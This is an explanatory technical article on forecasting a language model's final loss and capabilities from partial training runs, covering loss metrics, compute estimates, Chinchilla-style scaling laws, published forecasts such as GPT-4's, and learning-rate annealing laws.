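# Forecasting a finished AI model's capabilities from partial-run loss and compute data

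## The numbers a training run produces and what is forecast from them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage divided into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers train the network by running trillions of tokens through it in batches. After each batch, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

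During training, the developer records the model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, and its training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used so far. Both numbers are available from the first hours of a run, long before the model is usable. Developers use them to forecast what the finished model will be able to do, mostly to decide how to use an expensive run. The forecasts also interest people who worry about dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which disclosed the losses of the company's own models, proposed common limits on AI development based partly on such numbers.

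### A training run from start to finish

Few frontier developers describe a training run in full. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), and released the logs, data and copies saved during training for six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23.6 billion, called the active parameters, are used to process any one token.

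The team first pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it synthetic, in 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each. About every 250 steps the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training could restart if something went wrong. Late in the first phase the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and it kept jumping at nearly the same place until the engineers went back some 3,500 steps. During pretraining they went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times. The loss curve of a finished run therefore leaves out the discarded steps and the compute they used.

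The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and developers lower it at some point during training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a common picture of why this helps, in which the model is travelling down a river at the bottom of a valley. A high learning rate moves it quickly downstream but bounces it up the banks. Lowering the rate lets it settle, and the loss then reflects progress it had already made.

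Developers place this drop at different points. The K2 Team held the learning rate at its peak for all of the large model's pretraining and averaged the last few checkpoints, which partly substitutes for lowering the rate. The team then lowered it to a tenth of the peak during mid-training, a further stage on more carefully chosen text. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a gradual decline over 13.5 trillion tokens, a flat stretch, and a second decline over a final 300 billion. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the rate stays flat through the first of three stages and starts to fall in the second.

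The timing matters because loss can drop abruptly when the decline starts. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose loss did so at about 20 trillion tokens. The developers switched to better data at the same moment, so it is impossible to tell from the curve alone how much each change contributed to the drop.

This next-token training, including mid-training, produces the base model. Post-training then turns it into something people can use. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team merged the specialists into one model, trained that model further on demonstrations, and tested it for safety before release. The finished model consists of the post-trained model,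 the tools it will have in use, and its inference compute, which is the computation it uses while answering.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

For each token of a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and charge a penalty of −ln p. A certain and correct prediction costs nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. Loss is the average penalty over a text of T tokens:

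loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

The unit is the nat per token. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Suppose a text begins "The committee will meet" and continues "again next week", and the model gave those last three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The penalty for each token is the negative natural log of its probability, so the penalties are 1.386, 0.693 and 0.223. They add up to 2.303, and the loss is their average, 0.768 nats per token.

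Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among. The larger *K2-Horizon* models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 250,624 and a loss of 12.4. The largest of those models ended pretraining at a loss of 0.98, a perplexity of about 2.7.

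Loss per token has a defect, which is that a token is not a fixed amount of text. Each developer chooses a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and a tokenizer with a bigger vocabulary makes longer tokens that are harder to predict. Bits per byte divides the total penalty by the bytes of text instead:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Including leading spaces, the example's three tokens take up 16 bytes, an average of 5.33 bytes per token. The result is 0.768 ÷ (0.693 × 5.33), or about 0.21 bits per byte.

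*Parameter Golf* (2026), on a contest for compact language models, has more realistic figures. A tokenizer with 1,024 possible tokens averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and one with 8,192 averages about 3.7. The contest's starting model used the smaller vocabulary and scored 1.2244 bits per byte, or a loss of about 2.04. A model with the larger vocabulary would reach the same bits per byte at a loss of 3.14. Its raw loss would make it look far worse, though both models compress the text equally well.

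Converting loss to bits per byte does not make models with different tokenizers fully comparable. Bits per byte is tokens per byte times bits per token, and a tokenizer's effects on the two factors do not cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed this with models that had learned nothing. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of the same size gave such models scores 0.88 bits per byte apart on the same English text. Across 85 trained models that shared an architecture and training documents but had different tokenizers, bits per byte hardly tracked benchmark scores. The correlations on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a dependable measure would have correlations close to −1. This matters a good deal when comparing different developers' numbers, but not within a single run, where the tokenizer stays the same.

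### Training compute

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The model spends about two operations per parameter on each token when it makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

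PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This matches the estimate from multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens, which is 7.52 × 10²². The article also gives an example based on hardware use, in which 370,000 hours on H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip.

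For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number of active parameters. The largest *K2-Horizon* model therefore took about 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in pretraining. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which uses all its parameters on every token and was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, took about twice that, even though it has less than a tenth as many total parameters. A third model, with 4.7 billion active parameters, took one-seventh of the 32-billion model's compute on the same data, and its loss was only modestly higher. Compute therefore predicts loss well only among models that share a recipe.

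### Training loss and held-out loss

Training loss measures the model's prediction error on the current training batch. It is recorded at every step and requires no extra computation. The software scores each batch before the model learns from it, so training loss is a fair test when every token is new to the model. It is still a poor basis for a forecast, because the text changes from batch to batch and the model may have seen some of it before.

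Training loss can rise when the training text changes, as it did in the *K2-Horizon* logs. The largest model's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of its first phase. The team then changed the data mix, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps. After 8 trillion more tokens it had fallen to 0.98. The 0.88 and 0.98 figures measure performance on different text, and the team warns against comparing them. A forecaster who had only the loss curve might wrongly conclude that the 8 trillion tokens had made the model worse.

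Repetition is a growing problem because compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) points out. Developers respond by training on the same documents several times or on paraphrases of them, and a model can lower its loss on familiar text by memorising it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model made 100 passes over a small body of text. Its loss on unseen text reached a minimum of 4.015 on the sixteenth pass and rose from then on.

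Forecasters need the loss on held-out text, which is text the developer keeps out of the training data. *Byte Language Models* (2026) measures this loss on 18,523 documents from books, web pages, code, Wikipedia and other sources. It uses the same documents for every checkpoint and every smaller model, so the losses are comparable and forecasters can fit a trend line to them.

The evaluation set has to be clean, meaning that it doesn't overlap with the training data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a small model's loss on text that overlapped heavily with its training data was 0.13 nats lower than on clean text after one pass, and 0.55 nats lower after 48. The choice of documents also matters. OpenAI's main set is its internal code, and loss on code is weak evidence of how well a model predicts novels.

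### Two different forecasts

"Loss is predictable" can mean either of two things.

The better-known forecast comes from smaller completed runs. A developer trains a series of small models to the end and fits a scaling law, a formula that relates their final losses to compute, model size or data. The simplest form is

L(C) = E + λ × C^(−η)

where λ and η come from the fit and E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training can remove. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, spent 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on small models and used a fuller version of this formula to predict the held-out loss of a run with 300 times as much compute. Such a forecast needs no measurements from the large run itself: OpenAI made one for GPT-4 shortly after that run started, without using any of its partial results.

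The other forecast is made by fitting a curve to the losses from the early part of the run itself and extending it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, in which the researchers fitted a curve to the losses over the first 120 billion tokens and extrapolated to 200 billion. The forecast was close at three learning rates and poor at a fourth, which was so low that the loss had not yet begun to level off. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) reports that losses from between 5% and 15% of a run predicted the rest almost exactly. But that run used a training method without a learning-rate schedule, and the paper notes that the loss curves of ordinary runs are less regular.

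The small completed runs used to fit a scaling law have normally had their learning rate lowered by the end. A large run at its halfway point usually has not, so its loss is higher than the law predicts for the same compute. Plotting the unfinished run against the scaling law therefore makes it look behind schedule, and extending its loss curve without allowing for the drop in loss when the learning rate is lowered gives too high a forecast of the final loss.

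### From loss to hazardous capabilities

Both methods stop at loss, and hardly anyone outside a pretraining team cares about loss for its own sake. A forecast of danger needs a chain of inference:

loss so far → final loss → base-model benchmark scores → finished-model capabilities → hazardous capabilities

Each link adds its own error. The first carries the uncertainty about learning rates and changes of data.

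The second link, from final loss to benchmark scores, works better for averages than for single tests. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, but found individual tasks hard to predict. Scores can also drop without a matching spike in loss. During mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, scores on MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) fell by about 28 and 15 points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a model that made 64 passes over the same text kept improving on benchmarks even as its held-out loss got worse.

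Suppose, hypothetically, that the forecast of final loss has a standard error of 0.02 nats and that a benchmark score changes by 100 points per nat in that range. The error in the loss forecast alone makes the score uncertain by 2 points. If the scores of models with identical losses also vary by about 3 points, the combined error is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, and it carries into the third link. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic.

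At the third link, from base model to finished model, forecasts tend to be too low because developers use post-training to add ability. OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, drastically increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. Lower loss in the base model also doesn't guarantee a better finished model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models do better after fine-tuning if the developer skips lowering the learning rate during pre-training, even though that step reduces loss.

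The last step is to judge whether a capable finished model could contribute to severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The loss record is least useful for this step. Even with all of its own measurements, OpenAI said it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

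## Predicting final loss from smaller runs

To forecast a large run's loss from smaller ones, a developer first chooses the architecture, the tokenizer, the mix of training text, and rules for setting the learning rate and batch size at each scale. It then trains a series of small models, each with several times the compute of the last, and measures their final losses on the same held-out text. It fits a power law in compute C plus a constant, L(C) = E + λ × C^(−η), to these losses and puts the large run's compute into the formula. A forecast also needs a prediction interval, the range in which the final loss should fall with a stated probability.

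In a power law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible part of the loss, the part above the irreducible loss E, by the same factor. Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, finish at losses of 3.20, 2.80 and 2.52. The first increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.28, which is 0.7 times as much. If that ratio holds, the next two increases will lower the loss by 0.196 and 0.137, so a run with 100 times the compute of the third should finish at about 2.19. An endless series of these drops, starting from 3.20, would total 1.33, which puts E at 1.87.

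If the third run had finished at 2.53 instead, the ratio would be 0.675, the forecast would rise to 2.22 and E would rise to 1.97. An error of 0.01 in one small run would thus shift the forecast by almost 0.04 and the irreducible loss, E, by 0.10. E shifts most because it is the loss at infinite compute, which requires the longest extrapolation.

A forecaster can estimate a prediction interval with the bootstrap. This means drawing a random sample of the small runs, allowing repeats, refitting the formula, recording the forecast, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The spread of the forecasts shows how much the result depends on which small runs were used. It doesn't include random variation in the large run itself, and the method assumes that the formula still holds at a scale nobody has tried. The forecaster can partly check for these problems by leaving out the largest of the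 small models, predicting their losses from the rest, and measuring the error. But a test across a tenfold gap in compute is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a forecast across a 300-fold gap.

### The Chinchilla formula

Compute alone doesn't determine loss, because the same compute can go into a big model that reads little text or a small one that reads a lot. The standard formula that separates the two comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

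L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and a developer fits the five constants. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to learn how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. The division that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and in their setting it was about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four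 times its size trained with the same compute, and the formula is usually named after Chinchilla.

The fitting method affected the result. The researchers used a Huber penalty, which grows more slowly for large misses than squared error does, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. When they raised the threshold for what counts as a large miss, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly. The line of best results at each compute budget also bends slightly, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest. They left this bend out of the formula.

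Many developers use a simpler method from the same work. They train models of several sizes with the same compute budget and find the size with the lowest loss. *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* points out that this is easy to do but does not produce the full formula for loss. It shows which model to train, but not what loss any other combination of size and data would reach.

### The refit, and an example with 70 billion parameters

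Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the constants (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the file of a published graph, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very little text for their size and unusually high losses.

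| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |
| Standard error of the refit | 0.03 | 124.58 | 0.02 | 1293.23 | 0.02 |

Two faults explain most of the disagreement. First, the published β of 0.28 was rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the software that searched for the best constants averaged the penalty over the runs instead of summing it, which made the search stop too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this mistake.

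The early stop also made a confidence interval far too narrow. The original paper put the exponent for how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require around 600,000 training runs. They also found that the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refit gives about 20, which matches what Chinchilla used.

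A model with 70 billion parameters illustrates how the difference affects a forecast. Under the original constants, N^α is (70 × 10⁹)^0.34, or about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4 ÷ 4,868 = 0.083. With 0.35 trillion tokens, D^β is about 1,707, so the data term is 410.7 ÷ 1,707 = 0.241. Adding these terms to E gives a predicted loss of 2.01. The same arithmetic gives the other three rows.

| Fit | Training tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Forecast loss |
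|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.35 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.241 | 2.01 |
| Original | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refit | 0.35 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 2.02 |
| Refit | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

At 0.35 trillion tokens the forecasts are 0.01 apart, even though the two fits divide the loss up quite differently. They part ways as the data grows. Quadrupling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.08 under the original constants and by 0.05 under the refit. A second quadrupling, to 5.6 trillion, would give 1.88 and 1.94. With unlimited text, a model of this size that had already read 1.4 trillion tokens could still improve by 0.16 on the original constants and by less than half of that on the refit. (The unrounded original constants give 1.99 and 1.92, so the rounding alone shifts these forecasts by about 0.02.)

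The rows for 0.35 trillion tokens describe a finished run of that length, not the 1.4-trillion-token run a quarter of the way through, when its learning rate would still be high.

### Which small runs help most

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 models that others had trained. The models came from more than 40 families, and those within a family share an architecture and training data and differ only in size and amount of training. Choshen and colleagues then fitted over 1,000 scaling laws of the Chinchilla form, typically setting aside the largest model in a family and predicting its loss from the smaller ones.

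Extrapolating from smaller runs typically gave an error of about 4% at best. Some of that error is chance, because training starts from random parameter values, and changing the random seed that sets them can move the final loss by up to about 4%. On a loss of 1.94, that is 0.08, as much as the loss would fall from quadrupling the data under the original Chinchilla constants. Extrapolating was still much better than assuming that the large model would only match the best small one, which gave an average error of 18%.

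Using larger models in the fit generally improved forecasts, because they were closer in size to the target, but the effect was weak and uneven. A single model whose loss was unusual by chance could spoil a fit. In Pythia, a family of open models, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model made the forecasts worse, and cross-validation (leaving each model out in turn and predicting it from the others) did not identify it as the cause. The researchers therefore recommend fitting to about five models, which can be small. They prefer training five different sizes to training one size with several seeds, because different sizes average out random variation between runs and also show how loss changes with size. With enough models, even a Pythia target 34 times as large as the models in the fit was predictable.

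Choshen and colleagues also got better results from fitting to checkpoints throughout the small runs than from fitting to final losses alone. This is a little surprising, because the learning rate at a checkpoint is usually still high. They had to discard checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of each run, where loss is erratic. This cut the error for Pythia and for OPT, Meta's family of open models, from above 15% to between 4% and 10%.

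Their fits help explain the odd-looking values of B in the Chinchilla refit. Across families, A tends to rise with α and B with β, so the effects of a large B and a large β nearly cancel. Two fits can therefore have B values of 411 and 2,085 and still make similar forecasts over the range of the data. Anyone who compares constants one by one across papers will find differences that hardly affect the predicted loss, and may miss differences that affect it more.

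A developer short of money might take some constants from an existing model family and fit only the rest. In OLMo, another open family, this method used checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter models to predict the 7-billion model to within 1%. It was much less accurate for OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, where predictions were off by 37% from an 8.7-billion model and by 15% from a 30-billion model.

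### Models trained past the compute-optimal point

Few developers stop at 20 tokens per parameter now. A small model costs less to run, so it can be worth training one on far more text than is compute-optimal and accepting a higher loss for the compute spent. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had about 290 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues asked whether a scaling law would survive this, and rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the token multiplier M, which is D ÷ N:

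L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The step follows algebraically if α and β are equal. C and M determine N and D, so substituting them into the original formula turns both penalties into multiples of the same power of compute. The bracket is constant for any given M, so training on more text than is optimal should raise the whole curve of loss against compute without changing η, the rate at which compute reduces the loss.

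The researchers trained 104 models on three collections of text, with multipliers from 5 to 640. As predicted, the curves for multipliers of 20 and above ran almost parallel. They fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of them over-trained (an 11-million-parameter model at 320 tokens per parameter). The fitted formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a multiplier of about 640, to within 0.7%. The error was also 0.7% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

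Those five runs used little compute, but to choose them Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 models to find settings that performed well. They removed the models in one band of compute because those did better than the trend. A forecaster with less freedom to choose runs would probably predict less accurately. The losses also deviated from the curve at 5 tokens per parameter. The 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, has about 684 tokens per parameter, slightly more than any model in the experiment.

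An error of 0.7% is also larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is irreducible. In the refit's example, the 70-billion-parameter model finishes at a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the irreducible term E, so training can affect only the remaining 0.16. An error of 0.7% of the total is 0.014 nats, or 9% of that remainder. Lowering the loss by that much would take nearly three-quarters more tokens.

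### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A training run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI had built training methods meant to behave the same way at every scale. It made the forecast to test whether they did.

OpenAI fitted L(C) = a × C^b + c to the final losses of smaller models trained with the same methodology. This is the power law plus a constant in different notation, where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, because that code was convenient and plentiful. It chose loss as the measure because loss tends to be less noisy than other measures as compute changes.

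The small models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. This could describe the largest or the smallest of them, but according to the abstract, no model behind the forecasts used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast from those models alone, near the start of GPT-4's training run, and GPT-4's final loss was close to the fitted curve.

OpenAI called this "high accuracy" but gave no percentage. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and drew its graph with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so outsiders can see that the point lies near the line but cannot redo the fit. The LessWrong post *retrospective on gpt predictions after the release of gpt 4* compares its author's earlier forecast of 1.87 nats per word with an estimate of 1.85. The author inferred that estimate from GPT-4's score on an exam benchmark, using the same data on earlier models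 that had originally linked loss to exam scores, so the agreement is weak evidence about GPT-4's actual loss.

OpenAI's other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions and the score is the share that work. The pass rate on a problem is the fraction of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI used this relation:

−(average of ln(pass rate) over the problems) = α × C^(−k)

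The logarithm turns success rates into a penalty much like loss. With pass rates of 0.1 and 0.4 on two problems, the penalties are 2.303 and 0.916, and their average is 1.609. That average corresponds to a typical pass rate of 0.2. As compute grows, the formula takes the penalty towards zero and the pass rate towards 1. (The α here has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit cannot include a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. They were based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

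OpenAI's published graph shows a very close match for the third-easiest group. The predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 performed worse than predicted on the easiest group. Even so, this was a real test of a prediction made in advance, and it covered an ability that people care about more than loss. Its main weakness is that it excluded the 15 hardest problems, which are the most likely to show a large model doing something that small ones cannot. OpenAI itself said that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as Hindsight Neglect, a task on which bigger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

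### Forecasts registered in advance

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, has published its forecasts before seeing the results, so that it can't leave out the ones that miss. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe that turns any compute budget into a model configuration, and a series of models trained with it at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The team used the smaller models to predict the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the run itself.

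The team then tried a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that the model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and that the registered forecast was a loss of 2.252. The run finished with a lower loss, which was good for the people training it but was still a forecasting error. Errors in this direction matter if the forecast is meant to warn of a more capable model than expected.

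| Forecast | Large run | Compute gap | When made | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Up to 10,000 times | Shortly after the start | "High accuracy" |
| Gadre and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters, 900 billion tokens | 300 times | Not stated | Within 0.7% |
| Marin | 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 300 times | Registered in advance | Within 0.2% |
| Liang | 129 billion parameters, 16 billion active | Not stated | Before launch | Lower than forecast |

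These errors are far below the 4% that Choshen and colleagues found typical. This is probably because Marin and Gadre's team designed their small models for making predictions, whereas Choshen's team used model families as published, with their flaws. For example, one Pythia model exists in two versions because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and the two versions' losses differ by 40%. It would be unwise to assume Marin's accuracy for a developer whose small runs no outsider has seen. It would also be unwise to assume it for much larger runs, because Marin's two largest used about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model.

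### What breaks an extrapolation

Every forecast above assumes that the large run will follow the same recipe as the small ones. This assumption fails most easily when the training data differs. In the experiments that Choshen and colleagues reviewed, training on a different kind of text changed the loss by about 10%, using a different mix of the same kinds changed it by up to 6%, and removing duplicates changed it by about 5%. Changes of this size are much larger than the error of a forecast that is otherwise accurate to within 1%.

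The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the evaluation text. For models trained on web pages filtered for English, Gadre and colleagues found that the scaling law often made large errors in predicting loss on code but, to their surprise, worked on German. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* offers a partial remedy for changes of data. It reports that power laws, shifted by a constant, relate the losses of models trained on different datasets, and that these held up at 20 times the largest compute budget used to fit them. A developer still needs some runs on both datasets to fit the power law.

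The Chinchilla formula also treats repeated text as new, even the tenth time a model trains on the same document. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar scaling on web text and on code, but only for models that saw each document once. In the formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss, however little text there is, but a real model with too many parameters for its data can memorise that data and do worse on other text.

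Changing the architecture can alter all five constants. Choshen and colleagues found large differences between model families, including in the exponents, so a new design may start at a different loss and also improve faster or slower with scale. Borrowing constants worked for most of the families they tried but failed for the one encoder-decoder model, a design with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. A developer that tests a design at only one small size cannot tell whether its advantage will stay the same or shrink as the model grows.

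Hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size should change with model size. A learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. The recipe therefore needs a rule for how each setting changes with size. If the rule is poor, the large run's loss will land above the curve even though the data and architecture haven't changed. Badly tuned small models have higher losses than they should, which can make the fitted curve too steep and the forecast for the large run too low.

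Even with a fixed recipe, the formula may have the wrong functional form. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with one in which the effects of model size and data interact. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla form explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error within it. The interaction form was only slightly more accurate far outside the range. When both were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection of the runs, however, the Chinchilla form's error far outside the range was about six times that of the interaction form. A close fit to the small runs is therefore weak evidence that a formula will predict the large run's loss accurately, and the choice of which small runs to train can matter more than the choice of formula.

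*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their conclusions. Its own experiments varied the formula, the training set-up and the fitting method, and showed that such choices can easily change the result. It offers a checklist for reporting them, but concludes that no known set of precautions guarantees a good fit. An outsider therefore needs the small runs and the fitting code to check a forecast, because the fitted constants alone can hide mistakes. The Chinchilla paper's constants, for example, were corrected only two years after it was published.

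Sometimes the training recipe changes after the forecast is made. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes a deliberate policy of starting to train, watching the measurements and making changes along the way. The data mix and learning-rate schedule came from an earlier 8-billion-parameter model and mostly worked at the larger size. But the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to change the set-up mid-run to fix it. Small runs trained with the original recipe could not have accounted for that change.

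## Predicting final loss from the unfinished run's own curve

The large run's loss curve reflects mid-run changes to the recipe and chance variation in that run, which the small runs don't capture. Extending the curve overestimates the final loss for most runs, because the curve so far shows little or none of the drop that comes when the developer lowers the learning rate. The methods below therefore treat loss as a function of the whole learning-rate schedule, including the part still to come.

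### Two kinds of schedule

After a short warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its peak, most developers follow one of two schedules. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, call the cosine schedule the most popular for pretraining. It sets the rate r at step t to

r(t) = r_max × [(1 + a)/2 + (1 − a)/2 × cos(πt/T)]

where T is the planned number of steps and a, usually 0.1, is the final rate as a share of the peak. Halfway through, the rate is 55% of the peak. The decay is spread over the whole run, so every stretch of the curve mixes two effects, the model learning more and the model settling as the rate comes down. A developer also has to choose T before starting.

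The alternative is warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it near the end. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, calculate that the decay should typically take 10% to 20% of the steps. A developer using WSD can put off deciding when to stop. While the rate is constant, the loss curve follows a simple power law, which makes it easier to extrapolate, but it doesn't yet show any of the drop in loss that the decay will cause.

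### The annealing law

"Annealing" is another word for lowering the learning rate. Tissue and colleagues proposed this formula for the loss at any step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

L₀, A, C and α are fitted constants (C is not compute here). S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen and how long ago. It is the sum over all steps so far of a quantity m, which at each step equals 0.999 times its previous value plus the amount by which the rate has just fallen.

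The running quantity accounts for the delay in how loss responds to changes in the learning rate. When Tissue's team lowered the learning rate over a few hundred or a few thousand steps and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. They suspected the optimizer, the software that computes each update, because it also keeps a memory of past steps. Changing the length of part of that memory made no difference, and they did not identify the cause.

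They fitted the formula to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule:

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411 × S₂

They then predicted the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs on schedules not used in the fit, including one in which the learning rate rose and fell repeatedly. The average error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 nats.

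These constants show how inaccurate a forecast made by extending the line can be. A run of 60,000 steps might have a peak learning rate of 0.0002 that falls linearly to zero over the last 6,000 steps. Just before the decay, S₁ is 54,000 × 0.0002 = 10.8 and S₂ is zero. The decay adds only 0.6 to S₁ but raises S₂ to 0.167.

| Point in the run | Learning rate | S₁ | S₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
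| 30,000 steps | Peak | 6.0 | 0 | 2.788 |
| 54,000 steps | Peak | 10.8 | 0 | 2.744 |
| 60,000 steps, without the decay | Peak | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |
| 60,000 steps, with the decay | Zero | 11.4 | 0.167 | 2.672 |
| 30,000 steps, then a 3,000-step decay | Zero | 6.3 | 0.137 | 2.728 |

Extending the line from step 54,000 gives a forecast of 2.737, which is 0.065 above the actual final loss of 2.672. At a constant learning rate, the model would need about 315,000 steps to reach that loss. The last row describes a copy of the halfway checkpoint whose learning rate was lowered over 3,000 extra steps. Its loss is lower than the undecayed model's after 60,000 steps, so the halfway model is much better than its loss of 2.788 suggests.

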